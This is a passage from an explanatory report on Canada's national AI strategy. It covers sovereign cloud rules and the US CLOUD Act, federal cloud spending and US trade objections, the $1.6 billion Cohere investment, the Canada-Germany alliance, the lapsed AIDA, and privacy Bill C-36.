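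Federal rules use all three meanings.

| Federal rule or program | Data in Canada | Canadian-owned provider | Beyond foreign law and shut-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule for storing sensitive federal data | Preferred | Not required | Not required |
| Compute Access Fund, 80 percent rate | Required | Required | Not required |
| Proposed federal sovereign cloud | Required | Expected | Required |

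The Compute Access Fund's definition of a sovereign provider dates from November 2026. The provider must be incorporated in Canada, have its ownership and decision-making there, and store and process data there (McIntyre, 2026, *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*). An ISED spokesperson said the definition applies only to the fund. The Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, wants similar criteria for federal contracts in general.

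In *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty*, Geist (2026) objects that the fund's definition doesn't settle whose law governs the data, since two countries can both claim jurisdiction over it. A paper by government experts for the Treasury Board, which oversees federal administration, likewise warned that neither a Canadian supplier nor storage in Canada guarantees protection from foreign courts. It concluded that Ottawa has full legal control only if it runs the service itself or uses providers that operate entirely under Canadian jurisdiction, CJME reported.

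### How does the CLOUD Act work?

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is. Congress passed it after a long court fight over whether Microsoft had to give American investigators emails it stored in Ireland.

To get the contents of the hospital's files, American investigators would generally need a warrant from a US judge, who would have to find probable cause to believe the files contain evidence of a crime. The investigators would serve the warrant on the cloud company, whose staff could retrieve the records from Montréal. No Canadian judge would have to approve the warrant, and a US court could forbid the company from telling the hospital about it. Under the older treaty process, the US would ask the Canadian government for help and a Canadian court would be involved.

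The warrant requirement is a safeguard because it makes a demand for one suspect's file much more likely than a demand for every patient's. The company can also ask the court to weigh the conflict with Canadian law, though the court doesn't have to side with Canada.

Encryption protects data better if only the hospital holds the keys, because the company can then hand over only scrambled data. But this works better for storage than for AI. A model that summarises patient charts normally has to process them unscrambled, so the provider running it may be able to read them.

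Canada and the US announced talks on a CLOUD Act agreement in March 2022 and were still negotiating in 2025. Britain and Australia already have them. A Canadian agreement would let police in each country send certain orders directly to companies in the other, which would help Canadian investigators who now wait months for evidence from American platforms. It would also give providers a clearer right to challenge a US order that conflicts with Canadian law, as long as the customer isn't American and doesn't live in the US.

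An agreement could weaken data sovereignty, though. American investigators now have to request data held by purely Canadian companies through the treaty process, and an agreement might let them get it directly. US intelligence agencies also have separate powers that an agreement on criminal evidence wouldn't limit.

None of these safeguards prevents a cloud company from cutting off service. In June 2026, Anthropic cut access to AI models over a US "national security" order, according to a headline in Digital Journal. A similar order against a cloud company seems unlikely, but it could affect every patient in the hospital at once, whereas a warrant would probably affect only a few.

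### What is the federal sovereign cloud?

Shared Services Canada, the government's central IT agency, began asking suppliers about a sovereign cloud in August 2025. It wanted data to stay in Canada at all times (Shared Services Canada, 2025). It also wanted every provider, up to its ultimate parent company, to not be subject to foreign laws that allow access to the data without Canada's written consent or let a foreign government disrupt the service.

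Even Canadian companies may have trouble meeting this standard. Bell, for example, bought the American internet provider Ziply Fiber in 2025, which could give US courts a way to reach Bell's Canadian cloud, depending on how the company separates the two businesses. A cloud company from a friendly country such as Germany could also fail the standard, since German authorities can demand data too.

The agency plans to buy basic computing and storage, as well as platforms on which departments build their own software. The cloud would handle data at several levels of sensitivity. It would complement the government's other cloud contracts, so departments could keep using American companies for other work.

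The agency had launched the procurement by February 2026, according to Shared Services Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the responsible minister. The briefing says the process "prioritizes" Canadian-owned and controlled providers, which is weaker than requiring complete freedom from foreign law. The final contracts will show which standard the agency applied.

Existing rules are looser still, saying only that departments should prioritise computing facilities in Canada for sensitive data, including Protected B, a category that covers information such as medical and tax records. An American company's data centre in Montréal counts as a facility in Canada. The federal cloud also won't solve the hospital's problem directly, because provinces run the health systems. *The Global Battle for Data Control* (Geist, 2026) reports that Alberta has gone further with its own tender,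 which excludes providers subject to the CLOUD Act.

One part of the federal plan is already running. ThinkOn (2026), a Canadian cloud company, reports that it hosts the government's AI platform under a contract with Shared Services Canada. The platform's first application is CANChat, an AI assistant used by thousands of federal employees in 23 departments. This shows that a Canadian provider can host a useful government AI service, but an office chatbot is much easier to move than a tax or benefits system.

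The government is also looking for suppliers for its own data centres. In 2026 it invited companies to pre-qualify to supply a system that could support more than 150,000 virtual machines (software versions of computers that share physical hardware), according to Shared Services Canada's *Virtual Hosting Solutions Invitation to Qualify (ITQ)*. The invitation won't lead directly to a contract.

These projects fit the strategy's build-partner-buy approach fairly well. Ottawa can build by running its own data centres, partner with companies such as ThinkOn, and buy from American providers where the risk is acceptable. But the strategy doesn't specify which data each option should cover, and the phrase "when appropriate" leaves departments a lot of room to keep their current suppliers.

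The strategy also gives no budget for the sovereign cloud. After Budget 2025, The Hill Times complained in *Budget suggests Carney blinked again in pursuit of digital sovereignty* that the government still hadn't funded the idea despite a pledge in September 2025. Kervin (2026) reports in *Ottawa puts federal tech delivery under one roof* that a new organisation, Digital Transformation Canada, will combine federal technology functions and give procurement a bigger role. That might speed up decisions, but it doesn't pay for moving old systems.

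### How much does Ottawa spend on foreign cloud companies?

The Drop Times' *Canada’s Federal Cloud Procurement Draws Sovereignty and Lock-In Scrutiny* reports that a federal evaluation recorded nearly $300 million in use of cloud services from three American companies: about $204 million for Microsoft, $49.5 million for Amazon Web Services and $44.4 million for Salesforce. The available figures do not include the foreign share of all government cloud spending.

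Three US companies hold 85 percent of Canada's wider cloud market, according to Global News' *3 U.S. tech firms own 85% of Canada’s cloud market, report says* (2026). Their share of the government's cloud services could be higher or lower, since the government's security rules differ from those of private customers.

National Defence doubled its new contracts with US tech giants, signing $67.7 million worth with Microsoft, Amazon, Google and their Canadian subsidiaries (Cosh, 2026, *National Defence Has Doubled New Contracts With U.S. Tech Giants*). This is awkward for the government because a foreign shut-off could do the most damage in defence. The contracts may cover ordinary office software, so the total alone doesn't show how serious the risk is.

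Official records can make a supplier look more Canadian than it is. *Disguise Canadian?* (Collins, 2026) reported that the government described three companies working on a procurement chatbot as based in Ottawa, although all three have their headquarters abroad. Counting suppliers by billing address would therefore underestimate the foreign share. Counting them by ultimate owner would be more useful, and the government could require bidders to disclose who that is.

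After Amazon closed its Québec warehouses in January 2025, the federal government reviewed its relationship with the company. Officials concluded that relying on Amazon's cloud limited their leverage, according to Smith (2026) in *U.S. cites Canada's cloud sovereignty push as a trade irritant*.

### Why is the US objecting?

The US Trade Representative listed the sovereign cloud proposal in its annual report on foreign trade barriers on 31 March 2026. It objected that Canada would require data to stay in the country and would exclude suppliers subject to certain foreign laws. Smith noted that the report left out Canada's other condition, protection from a foreign shut-off.

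The complaint was new in 2026; according to Geist, the 2025 report didn't mention Canada in connection with cloud computing. The 2026 edition criticises more than 30 countries for restricting data, from China to allies such as France and Japan, but never mentions the CLOUD Act as a reason for those restrictions. The CCIA (2026), an American technology industry group, welcomed the report's focus on digital trade, including restrictions on cloud services.

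The American companies have a legitimate commercial grievance, since the plan would exclude them from some contracts however good their services are. But *Heads They Win, Tails We Lose* (Geist, 2026) argues that Washington created the problem by claiming access to data abroad and now treats the remedy as a trade barrier. That seems right for sensitive government records, though it is less convincing as a defence of favouring Canadian companies for work that involves no sensitive data.

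Canada also has a fairly strong legal position. Shared Services Canada invoked a national security exception that exempts the procurement from all of Canada's trade agreements. The US would have little basis for a challenge under the Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA) anyway, because its procurement chapter doesn't apply to Canada and its digital trade chapter excludes government purchases.

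But the US can put pressure on Canada without winning a legal case. CUSMA came up for its first joint review in 2026. If all three countries agree to extend it, it will last until 2042. Otherwise, they will review it every year until it expires in 2036, according to PwC's *Tax Insights*. RBC reported that the US was expected to seek separate side deals and that Canada's trade minister was open to them. Such a deal could easily include a promise to loosen the cloud rules.

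Washington could also use Section 301, a US law that lets the government impose tariffs in response to trade practices it considers unfair. According to Appleton's *The Rules Washington Is Writing*, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer has announced that alleged discrimination against American technology companies will be a target.

Smith reported that Greer had named Canada's online streaming and online news laws as priorities, so the sovereign cloud wasn't the main digital issue before the review. Despite US pressure, Ottawa gave Canadian-owned providers a higher subsidy in November, although that program lacks the stricter legal test the US had objected to.

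### Is a sovereign cloud worth the cost?

Moving a large system is expensive because staff have to rewrite software, retrain users and often run the old and new versions side by side. Canadian providers also have fewer customers to spread their costs across. But staying with the same provider can become expensive too. The federal evaluation found that some departments had become locked in to a provider after investing time and money in its services, which makes it harder to refuse a price increase.

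Service quality may be a bigger problem. The largest American companies offer more tools and can afford larger security teams. Records that are safe from a US warrant but easier for criminals to steal wouldn't be better protected overall. Smaller companies can respond by combining their strengths. ThinkOn, Hypertec, Aptum and eStruxture have put together a joint government cloud, according to BetaKit's *Canadian cloud providers unite to launch sovereign cloud offering for government*. Ottawa should still test it against the same security standards as its American rivals.

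Some experts doubt that Canada needs to own so much of the technology. Speakers at a webinar described in *Push for sovereign AI in Canada masks the real issues* (Lowey, 2026) pointed out that France and Germany use American cloud services under local rules that protect control of the data. The consulting firm Deloitte also argues that a system can meet sovereignty requirements without using only components from Canadian companies.

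They are right about components, since even a Canadian-owned data centre runs on foreign chips. But France is a poor example of a relaxed approach, because its certification for sensitive government data requires cloud providers to be at least 61 percent EU-owned and immune from non-EU law. A European company can still run American software under those rules. This arrangement reduces the legal risk, but the company still depends on an American supplier for updates.

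The loose meaning of "sovereign" also helps foreign providers. An American company can advertise a service as sovereign because it stores data in Canada, employs local staff or lets customers hold their own encryption keys. These features can be valuable, but the company remains under US jurisdiction. BetaKit's *What Canada’s AI strategy gets wrong about sovereignty* criticises Ottawa for applying the word to different programs without a consistent standard. Buyers would learn much more from separate labels for storage, ownership and legal exposure.

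Complete independence isn't possible, as the Treasury Board paper acknowledges, so the government has to decide which risks are worth paying to remove. Public weather data can stay with almost any competent provider, while intelligence files justify a government-owned system. A sensible first step for the Montréal hospital would be to keep an up-to-date copy of its records with a Canadian-controlled provider, along with software that can open them. The copy wouldn't protect the records from an American warrant, but doctors could keep working if the main service became unavailable.

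## How will the government support Canadian AI companies, and with which allies?

The government plans to buy shares in Canadian AI companies, buy more of their products and pay for more AI researchers. Its largest step so far was agreeing on 29 October 2026 to invest up to $1.6 billion in the Toronto AI company Cohere. That is more than three times the size of the growth fund the strategy promised for AI companies as a whole.

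The case for having a Canadian supplier of AI models is fairly good, but this deal is harder to judge because the government is keeping the terms secret. Canada's main ally in AI is Germany, although the most concrete tie between the two countries' AI industries is a private merger.

### Why do Canadian startups end up abroad?

ISED writes that nearly 70 percent of Canadian-led startups end up headquartered outside Canada. According to Nichols, Solomon told BetaKit that Canada plants the seed and grows the plant, and then "someone else harvests it".

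The strategy gives no source for the 70 percent figure. The figure closely matches a 2025 analysis by the venture firm Leaders Fund, which found that only about 32 percent of promising Canadian-led startups founded in 2024 had their headquarters in Canada, counting only companies that had raised at least US$1 million. If this is the source, the figure covers only well-funded startups founded in a single year and shouldn't be applied to Canadian startups in general. "Canadian-led" can also include companies whose founders moved to California years earlier, so some of these companies were never based in Canada.

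ISED ranks Canada fifth in the world for AI venture capital, with $3.1 billion invested in 2025, but says a small number of deals took much of the money. Cohere alone raised at least US$500 million that year, which would be more than a fifth of the total. A smaller company that needs $50 million to expand may have to seek it in the United States, where investors often prefer companies close to home.

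### How would the Tech Growth Fund work?

The $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund is supposed to fill this gap with "flexible growth capital", sometimes in exchange for shares. If it puts $20 million into a company that investors value at $80 million, the company is then worth $100 million and the government owns 20 percent. If a buyer later pays $300 million, the government gets $60 million, or less if the company has since issued more shares. With a loan, it would get back only the $20 million plus interest. But if the company fails, the shares will probably be worthless.

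Owning a stake in a company doesn't by itself let the government keep it in Canada. The other shareholders can usually outvote a 20 percent owner, so the government would need either a veto over any sale or a contract requiring the company to keep its headquarters in Canada. AI for All says the fund will help companies "remain anchored in Canada" but doesn't mention a veto or such a contract. Foreign takeovers are a real risk, as the American chipmaker AMD's recent purchase of Taalas, a Canadian AI chip startup, shows.

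The startup fund is meant to take smaller stakes, while the $25 billion Canada Strong Fund would make larger investments in "national champions", according to The Deep Dive's *Carney Government's National AI Strategy to Launch Startup Fund*. In July, Solomon said Ottawa might also lead some investment rounds, as Cole (2026) reported in *AI minister says Ottawa considering taking the lead on AI investment rounds*. The lead investor normally negotiates the price and main terms, which the other investors accept. Leading a round would give the government more influence, but officials have much less practice than venture capitalists at pricing startups.

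By December, some of the money for growing companies was moving:

- **Later-stage capital:** A federal plan from October puts $675 million toward later-stage companies, according to Kervin (2026) in *Ottawa moves to strengthen venture and growth capital investment in Canada*. It probably comes from the $1.75 billion for venture capital in Budget 2025.
- **AI investment:** MobileSyrup's *Federal government announces $500 million round of AI funding* (2026) reported another announcement in mid-October. The amount fits the Tech Growth Fund, but it also fits the expansion of the Regional AI Initiative.
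- **Tax relief:** The Canada Growth Incentive in Budget 2026 resembles an American tax break that benefits founders, employees and investors who hold shares in qualifying small companies.

Private investors are also putting more money into growing companies. In September, RBC, Canada's largest bank, launched a $1 billion growth fund for Canadian technology companies (Nichols, 2026, *RBC launches billion-dollar Canadian tech growth fund*). That month, Radical Ventures had more than US$1 billion in commitments for later-stage AI companies (Friesen, 2026, *Canadian institutions back AI’s expensive growth years*), though its fund is global, so much of the money may go abroad. Still, the two funds weaken the argument that only Ottawa can close the gap, and they give the government experienced partners to invest with.

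### The government as a customer

The government also wants to use its Buy Canadian policy to be a "strategic anchor customer" for Canadian AI companies. A contract can be better for a startup than an investment because it brings in revenue without the founders giving up shares.

But the policy wasn't designed for startups. When it took effect in December 2025, it applied first to contracts worth $25 million or more, which few young companies can win. Ottawa's last program for buying from innovative companies failed because departments didn't spend what they were supposed to. AI startups would probably gain more from a quick way for departments to buy a $200,000 pilot project than from extra points in competitions for large contracts.

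The government will also have to decide which companies count as Canadian. Tenstorrent, a chip company founded in Canada but now based in the United States, has reportedly lobbied Ottawa for sovereign AI contracts. Nichols reports that when BetaKit asked Solomon about this, he said it was "great" if a company still invested, hired and did business in Canada. That test is much looser than Canadian ownership, and a foreign company such as Amazon could pass it.

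### Researchers, founders and work permits

The strategy raises the number of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs by about half, to nearly 200. The chairs are a proven way to support research, which was already Canada's strength, because the professors who hold them also train graduate students. The chairs do less to address the long-standing complaint that too little of that research turns into Canadian businesses.

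The $130 million for commercialization at the three National AI Institutes addresses that complaint more directly. Part of it will pay for Founders-in-Residence, entrepreneurs who work at an institute and try to build companies from its research. ISED also expects the institutes to write guides for using AI in particular sectors and give companies technical help.

The strategy's model for turning research into companies is the Venture Scientist Fund, which Mila and the investment firm Inovia Capital launched in January 2026. It has US$100 million for more than 55 companies, or at most about US$1.8 million each on average. That is enough to start a company, but those that succeed will soon need the larger investments that the Tech Growth Fund is supposed to provide.

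The government will expand the Global Talent Stream, an existing program that aims to process work permits for foreign specialists in about two weeks. The permit normally ties a worker to one employer, so an engineer who wants to leave and start a company usually needs permanent residency first. The government's promise to "align" permanent residency with the program may therefore matter more to startups than a faster permit. The strategy sets no dates for the chairs or the immigration changes.

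### What does Cohere do?

Cohere sells only to businesses and governments, so it is less familiar to the public than OpenAI. According to Cohere, its products in 2025 included the Command A text models, the search tools Embed and Rerank, and North, a platform for AI agents. If a bank employee asked a question, for example, Embed could find related passages in thousands of internal documents, Rerank could put the most relevant first, and Command could use them to write an answer.

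Cohere's main selling point is that customers keep control of their data. According to the investment research site Sacra, about 85 percent of its revenue comes from private deployments, in which the customer runs the model on computers it controls, so Cohere doesn't need to hold the customer's files. This solves much of the problem that encryption can't, because the hospital in the previous section could have a model summarise patient charts without sending them to an outside company.

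Cohere's models are well behind the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in general ability. Cohere designed Command A to run on two GPUs, which makes it cheap to install but limits what it can do. The government implicitly acknowledges the gap, since it expects the new money to let Cohere build "far more advanced models", according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). A weaker model may be good enough for searching documents or drafting routine letters, but the gap matters much more for difficult programming or tasks that take an agent many hours.

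Cohere is growing quickly. Its annual recurring revenue rose by more than 165 percent in the year to September 2026, and its customer count rose 20-fold to 300 (Dina, 2026, *‘Frontier fatalism’*). These figures imply that revenue per customer fell by almost 90 percent, so either most new customers are small or Cohere now counts customers differently. Revenue is therefore the better measure of its growth.

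### What is Canada getting for $1.6 billion?

The government had already promised Cohere up to $240 million for computing in December 2024. In September 2025, the federally owned Business Development Bank and another investor together committed $100 million to the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025). The bank had therefore owned a stake in Cohere for a year when Carney announced the 2026 investment and said "now, Canada has a stake in it".

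The new investment is part of a funding round that Cohere hopes will reach $7 billion. The full round would value the company at $35.7 billion, including the new money. At that price, Canada's maximum investment of $1.6 billion (about US$1.14 billion) would buy about 4.5 percent of Cohere. Germany's Schwarz Group, a large retailer, leads the round and had earlier committed US$600 million, but the Canadian government could become the round's largest investor.

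In return, Cohere has made several promises:

- create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030
- commit at least $1.7 billion to more computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030
- stay incorporated in Canada and keep a Canadian headquarters
- put money into joint research in Canada and offer openings to students and new graduates
- continue its safety work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute

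The government will pay in stages and require regular progress reports. This is sensible because it can presumably withhold money if Cohere falls short. A thousand jobs would be a poor return on their own, so the deal's value depends mostly on the shares and the models. The computing promise is useful but modest. At roughly $25 million per megawatt, the price implied by the data-centre estimates above, $1.7 billion would pay for about 70 MW. OpenAI's site in Texas was designed for about 17 times that capacity.

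Nichols reported in late November that Canadians shouldn't expect to learn much more about the terms. A private company has good reasons to hide some details from competitors, but the government could publish the size of its stake, whether it can block a sale, and what happens if Cohere breaks its promises. Publishing these details wouldn't reveal anything about the technology.

Private investors have their own money at risk, which is some reassurance about the price. But several of them have other reasons to invest. Nvidia sells the chips that Cohere needs, and Bell is a Cohere customer. They could benefit from Cohere's growth even if its shares did badly, whereas the government says it is making a "commercial investment".

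Cohere is also becoming less purely Canadian. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) reports that it has more than 60 investors. In April, Cohere announced a merger with the German AI company Aleph Alpha, and by late October it was completing the purchase. The combined company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026). This arrangement fits the promise of "a Canadian headquarters", which is weaker than a promise to run the whole company from Canada.

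### Is Canada one of only four countries with a large language model?

At the strategy's launch, Carney cited a claim that only four countries, including Canada, have a large language model, which is false if taken literally. The United States, China and Canada have them, and France has Mistral, a rival of Cohere according to the University of Toronto's *Nvidia, Salesforce double down on Canadian AI startup Cohere*. Companies or institutes in South Korea, Israel, Japan and the United Arab Emirates have also built their own models, as has Aleph Alpha, the German company Cohere is buying.

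Carney may have meant countries with a company that develops advanced models and sells them worldwide. Four is a more defensible count by that standard, although South Korea still has a strong claim to be included. The strategy more cautiously calls Canada home to "one of only a handful of frontier model companies". Even this requires a generous definition of "frontier", given how far Cohere is behind the leaders.

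Carney also says that Canadian businesses and public services can have a Canadian model process their data under Canadian law, which matters more than the number of countries. But they could keep their data under Canadian law by running a foreign open model on Canadian computers too. The main advantage of a domestic developer is that it could keep improving the model if foreign companies stopped releasing new open models.

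### What is the alliance with Germany?

Canada and Germany launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026. The idea is that middle-sized countries can pool enough research, computing power and government purchasing to offer an alternative to the American and Chinese giants. The two governments plan to:

- use common AI models and share digital infrastructure
- improve companies' access to capital
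- carry out joint research
- take similar approaches to safety and use the same tests to evaluate AI

ISED wants to add more members and open up government contracts to companies across the alliance. It gives no budget, deadline or list of countries it hopes will join.

The alliance shows some early signs of cooperation. *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (Rieger, 2026) reports that Solomon and Germany's digital minister announced further collaboration in September at ALL IN, a Canadian AI conference. The Cohere merger could eventually supply the common models, and Schwarz Group's investment shows that German money is available. But private companies made those deals and might have done so without the alliance. A joint contract that neither government could have offered alone would be better evidence that the alliance works.

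The alliance could also conflict with Canada's other rules. A German supplier may fail the proposed test for the federal sovereign cloud, and the Buy Canadian policy favours domestic companies. Ottawa will have to make exceptions for its allies if it wants German departments to buy Canadian AI in return.

### Other partners and open-source AI

Canada signed 20 economic and defence partnerships in the year before the launch. Eleven cover AI according to the strategy, or 12 according to Carney. Britain is working with Canada on AI safety, standards and defence, and Australia's AI Safety Institute is sharing its expertise in evaluating models. Canada, Australia and India are also setting up a technology partnership. Some of these agreements may lead to little more than meetings, but Canada's entry into Europe's supercomputer program could give researchers access to supercomputers.

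Canada is also working with wealthy Gulf states, although they aren't part of the "coalition of aligned democracies" that ISED describes. The United Arab Emirates is investing in Canadian data infrastructure and AI projects, and Canada has agreements with Qatar and Saudi Arabia. Replacing an American owner with an Emirati one would diversify Canada's suppliers but wouldn't bring them under Canadian control.

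The government also promises to lead an international effort to fund open-source AI, which people can inspect and adapt. At home, it will help create a library of suitable tools for researchers, small firms and non-profits. This could be one of the cheapest ways to reduce dependence on foreign companies, because nobody can withdraw a model that users have already downloaded. But the strategy attaches no money to the pledge, and keeping a library secure takes continuous work. The pledge is also somewhat at odds with the government's support for Cohere, whose Command A model can be downloaded but not used commercially without a licence.

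### Should Canada back national champions?

The best argument for backing Cohere is that it would give Canada a fallback if foreign companies or governments withdrew their models, as Anthropic did in June 2026 under a US order. A Canadian alternative could keep important services running even if it were less capable, and it would give Ottawa more leverage with foreign suppliers. The protection is incomplete because Cohere still needs American-designed chips, but those already in Canada would keep working.

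A successful company also tends to produce more companies, because its employees learn how to build and sell a product, and some of them leave to found startups or invest in them. Canada loses much of this benefit when its best firms move away. If the government buys shares in a company instead of giving it a grant, the public can also receive part of the profit.

The danger is that politicians will choose badly. Several technology leaders told The Logic that the plan's success could depend on whether Ottawa lets private investors decide how to spend the money. The Cohere deal concentrates the risk because it puts $1.6 billion, equal to about two-thirds of all the new money in the strategy, into one company. Ministers have called Cohere's success a matter of national sovereignty, so they may find it hard to refuse if the company later needs more money.

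Another problem is that the government would be both an owner and a customer of the same companies. The Deep Dive's *Canada To Fund AI Firms And Take Equity Stakes* calls this a "governance trap" because rivals may doubt that Ottawa chooses suppliers fairly. A Canadian startup competing with Cohere for a federal contract would have good reason to worry. Separate teams for investing and buying would help, as would publishing the bid scores when Cohere wins a contract.

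Favouring Canadian models could also slow the adoption the strategy is meant to encourage. A business that gets poor results from a weaker model may conclude that AI isn't useful. The government can mostly avoid this by using Cohere where control of the data matters and letting departments and businesses choose the best product for everything else.

Canada has already lost one leading, publicly backed AI company to a foreign buyer. Element AI of Montréal raised about US$257 million, including money from Québec's government and its public pension manager. In 2020 it agreed to sell itself to the American company ServiceNow for about US$230 million. Cohere has much more revenue than Element AI did, and its promise to keep a Canadian headquarters offers some protection, but the public doesn't know whether that promise would bind a new owner.

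## What laws are planned, and how do they differ from the lapsed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act?

The Canadian government has tabled two bills on specific issues and isn't planning a general AI law. Bill C-36 covers how companies use personal information, and Bill C-34 covers social media and chatbots. Neither bill would add safety rules for software that controls factory machinery, for example.

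The lapsed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) would have made companies check risky AI systems for harm and bias before anyone complained. Bill C-36 relies more on individuals, who could ask why a computer rejected them and dispute the decision. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, and the privacy rules probably won't take effect until 2029 or 2030.

### What would AIDA have done?

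The government introduced AIDA on 16 June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. The rest of the bill was mostly about privacy. AIDA applied to companies that developed, sold or ran AI systems in trade between provinces or countries. Most of its duties covered only "high-impact" systems, a term the original text left for cabinet to define.

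A company responsible for a high-impact system would have had to:

- assess the risks of harm and biased output, and reduce them
- monitor whether its safeguards worked
- publish a plain-language description of the system
- notify the minister if the system caused serious harm or was likely to

AIDA defined harm as physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to their property, or economic loss. It defined biased output as a decision, recommendation or prediction that unjustifiably disadvantaged someone because of their race, sex, disability or another ground in human rights law.

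Breaking these rules could have cost a company up to $10 million or 3 percent of its global revenue, whichever was greater. The maximum was $25 million or 5 percent for the worst offences, such as knowingly releasing a system likely to cause serious harm, and individuals could have gone to prison. The minister could also have ordered a company to stop using a dangerous system. To help enforce the law, the minister could have named an official from the minister's department to be AI and Data Commissioner.

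In late 2023, François-Philippe Champagne, then industry minister, proposed amendments to make the act much more specific. They listed seven high-impact uses: employment, access to services, biometrics, content moderation and recommendation, health care, courts and tribunals, and policing. They also added duties for general-purpose systems such as the models behind ChatGPT and gave the commissioner more powers.

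### Why did AIDA fail?

Many critics thought the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was written in the wrong order, because Parliament would have approved large penalties before cabinet decided which systems they applied to. Neither companies nor the people the act was supposed to protect could tell whether it covered them.

They also objected that the commissioner would work for a department that also promoted the AI industry. The act did not cover the federal government's own AI, and its definition of harm covered individuals but not groups or society, so a system that flooded an election with false stories might have done enormous damage without meeting it.

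AIDA also had supporters, including Yoshua Bengio, the Montréal researcher who founded Mila. He urged Parliament to pass it quickly because he thought regulations could improve an imperfect law, while having no law left people exposed. The 2023 amendments addressed some of the complaints about vagueness, but they came more than a year into the process and gave MPs a substantially different act to study.

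Bill C-27 combined AIDA with privacy legislation. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026), an analysis by a Canadian law firm, says the combination drew wide criticism and slowed the bill down. MPs were still working through the privacy part when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued in January 2025. Prorogation ends a session and normally kills unfinished government bills, so AIDA died with the rest of C-27.

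The new government concluded that it should legislate on the subjects separately. According to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026), the strategy pointed to targeted laws for AI risks. Separate bills are easier to pass, but the targeted laws can replace AIDA only if they cover the main risks.

### What would Bill C-36 change?

Solomon introduced C-36 on 15 June 2026, 11 days after the strategy came out. The bill is the third attempt in six years to replace the privacy rules in the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which date from 2000. The replacement would be called the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. The comparison below draws mainly on *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)* (2026), a guide from another law firm, Osler.

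| Issue | PIPEDA today | Bill C-36 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status of privacy | A right | A "fundamental right", still balanced against business needs |
| Inferred data | Not mentioned in the definition of personal information | Counts as personal information |
| Children's data | No specific definition | Sensitive for everyone under 18 |
| Automated decisions | No specific rules | Disclosure, explanation and a chance to contest |
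| Data leaving Canada | Comparable protection if a contractor handles it | A privacy assessment first, then steps to reduce the risks |
| Deletion | No separate right | A right to request it, with exceptions |
| Administrative fines | None | Up to $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue |

The rule on inferred data may matter most for AI. A shop's software might guess from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant. Under C-36, that guess would clearly be her personal information, so the shop would need a legal basis for using it.

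Companies would have to protect children's data more carefully and keep it for no longer than its sensitivity justifies. They would also lose one of their grounds for refusing to delete it. The bill doesn't require a parent's consent, but a parent could exercise a child's rights unless the child was able and wanted to exercise them personally.

The deletion right would cover data that a company collected illegally or no longer needs, and data for which the person has withdrawn consent. Osler reports that officials said it would let people ask a company to take down deepfakes of them. A company could refuse some requests if deleting the data would harm the company more than keeping it would harm the person. The company would have to tell the regulator when it relied on this exception, which should discourage weak refusals.

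The bill would also give AI developers more freedom to use personal information. A company could use it without consent for internal research after removing direct identifiers, and Osler thinks this could include machine learning. A company could also collect, use or share personal information without consent for a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the foreseeable harm to the person, if it first assessed and reduced the privacy risks. Fasken says the wider exceptions could help with training AI on publicly accessible information.

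C-36 would not apply to properly anonymized data. C-27 would have required that nobody could possibly be identified from such data, a standard many considered impossible to meet. C-36 requires only that there be no "reasonably foreseeable risk" of identification, which is more realistic but depends on how well companies foresee new ways to identify people.

### How strong are the penalties?

The ordinary maximum penalty is $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater. A company with $1 billion in revenue could pay up to $30 million. For a company with less than about $333 million in revenue, the maximum would be $10 million, though the regulator would have to consider the company's ability to pay.

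Courts could impose fines of up to $25 million or 5 percent of revenue for the worst offences, such as knowingly hiding a data breach. People could also sue for their losses, but only after an official finding against the company, a conviction, or a compliance agreement.

These maximums match those in C-27, but they don't apply to every violation. Osler's list of violations that carry an administrative fine includes failing to publish information about automated decision systems, but not refusing to explain a particular decision or failing to assess the risks of sending data abroad. For those two, the regulator would first have to order the company to comply, and a court could then fine the company for knowingly ignoring the order.

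This weakens two of the bill's most prominent protections. A bank could put off spending money on explaining its algorithm until the regulator told it to. Adding both duties to the list would be one of the simplest improvements MPs could make.

Companies would also avoid administrative fines if they were following an approved privacy certification program when they broke the rules. That gives them a good reason to join one, so it matters how demanding the programs are. The bill leaves the approval criteria to later regulations.

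### Would it stop surveillance pricing?

Surveillance pricing means using someone's personal data to decide how much to charge them. For example, an airline might infer from a customer's searches that she needs to get to a funeral, and raise her fare. The government presented C-36 as a way to prevent this, but The Next Web's *Canada wants to stop companies from using your data* noted that the details were missing.

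Osler's guide describes no separate rule on pricing, so the limits would have to come from the bill's general provisions. The airline's inference would count as personal information, and the airline could use it only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate, even if the customer had clicked "I agree". Breaking this rule could lead to a fine, which wasn't the case under C-27.

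The airline would also find it hard to avoid asking for consent. The exceptions for business activities and legitimate interests don't apply when a company uses data to influence someone's behaviour or decisions. But the airline could argue that it was only setting a price, not influencing anyone.

A general test has some advantages, because a blanket ban might also catch student discounts and loyalty points, which most people don't object to. But it leaves companies and customers guessing until the regulator issues guidance or decides a case. A clause banning price increases based on sensitive or inferred data would settle the worst cases immediately.

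### What would Bill C-34 require of platforms and chatbots?

Marc Miller, the minister for Canadian identity and culture, introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. It would create a legal duty of care for large social media platforms and major AI chatbots. Each service would have to write a digital safety plan, carry it out and satisfy a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

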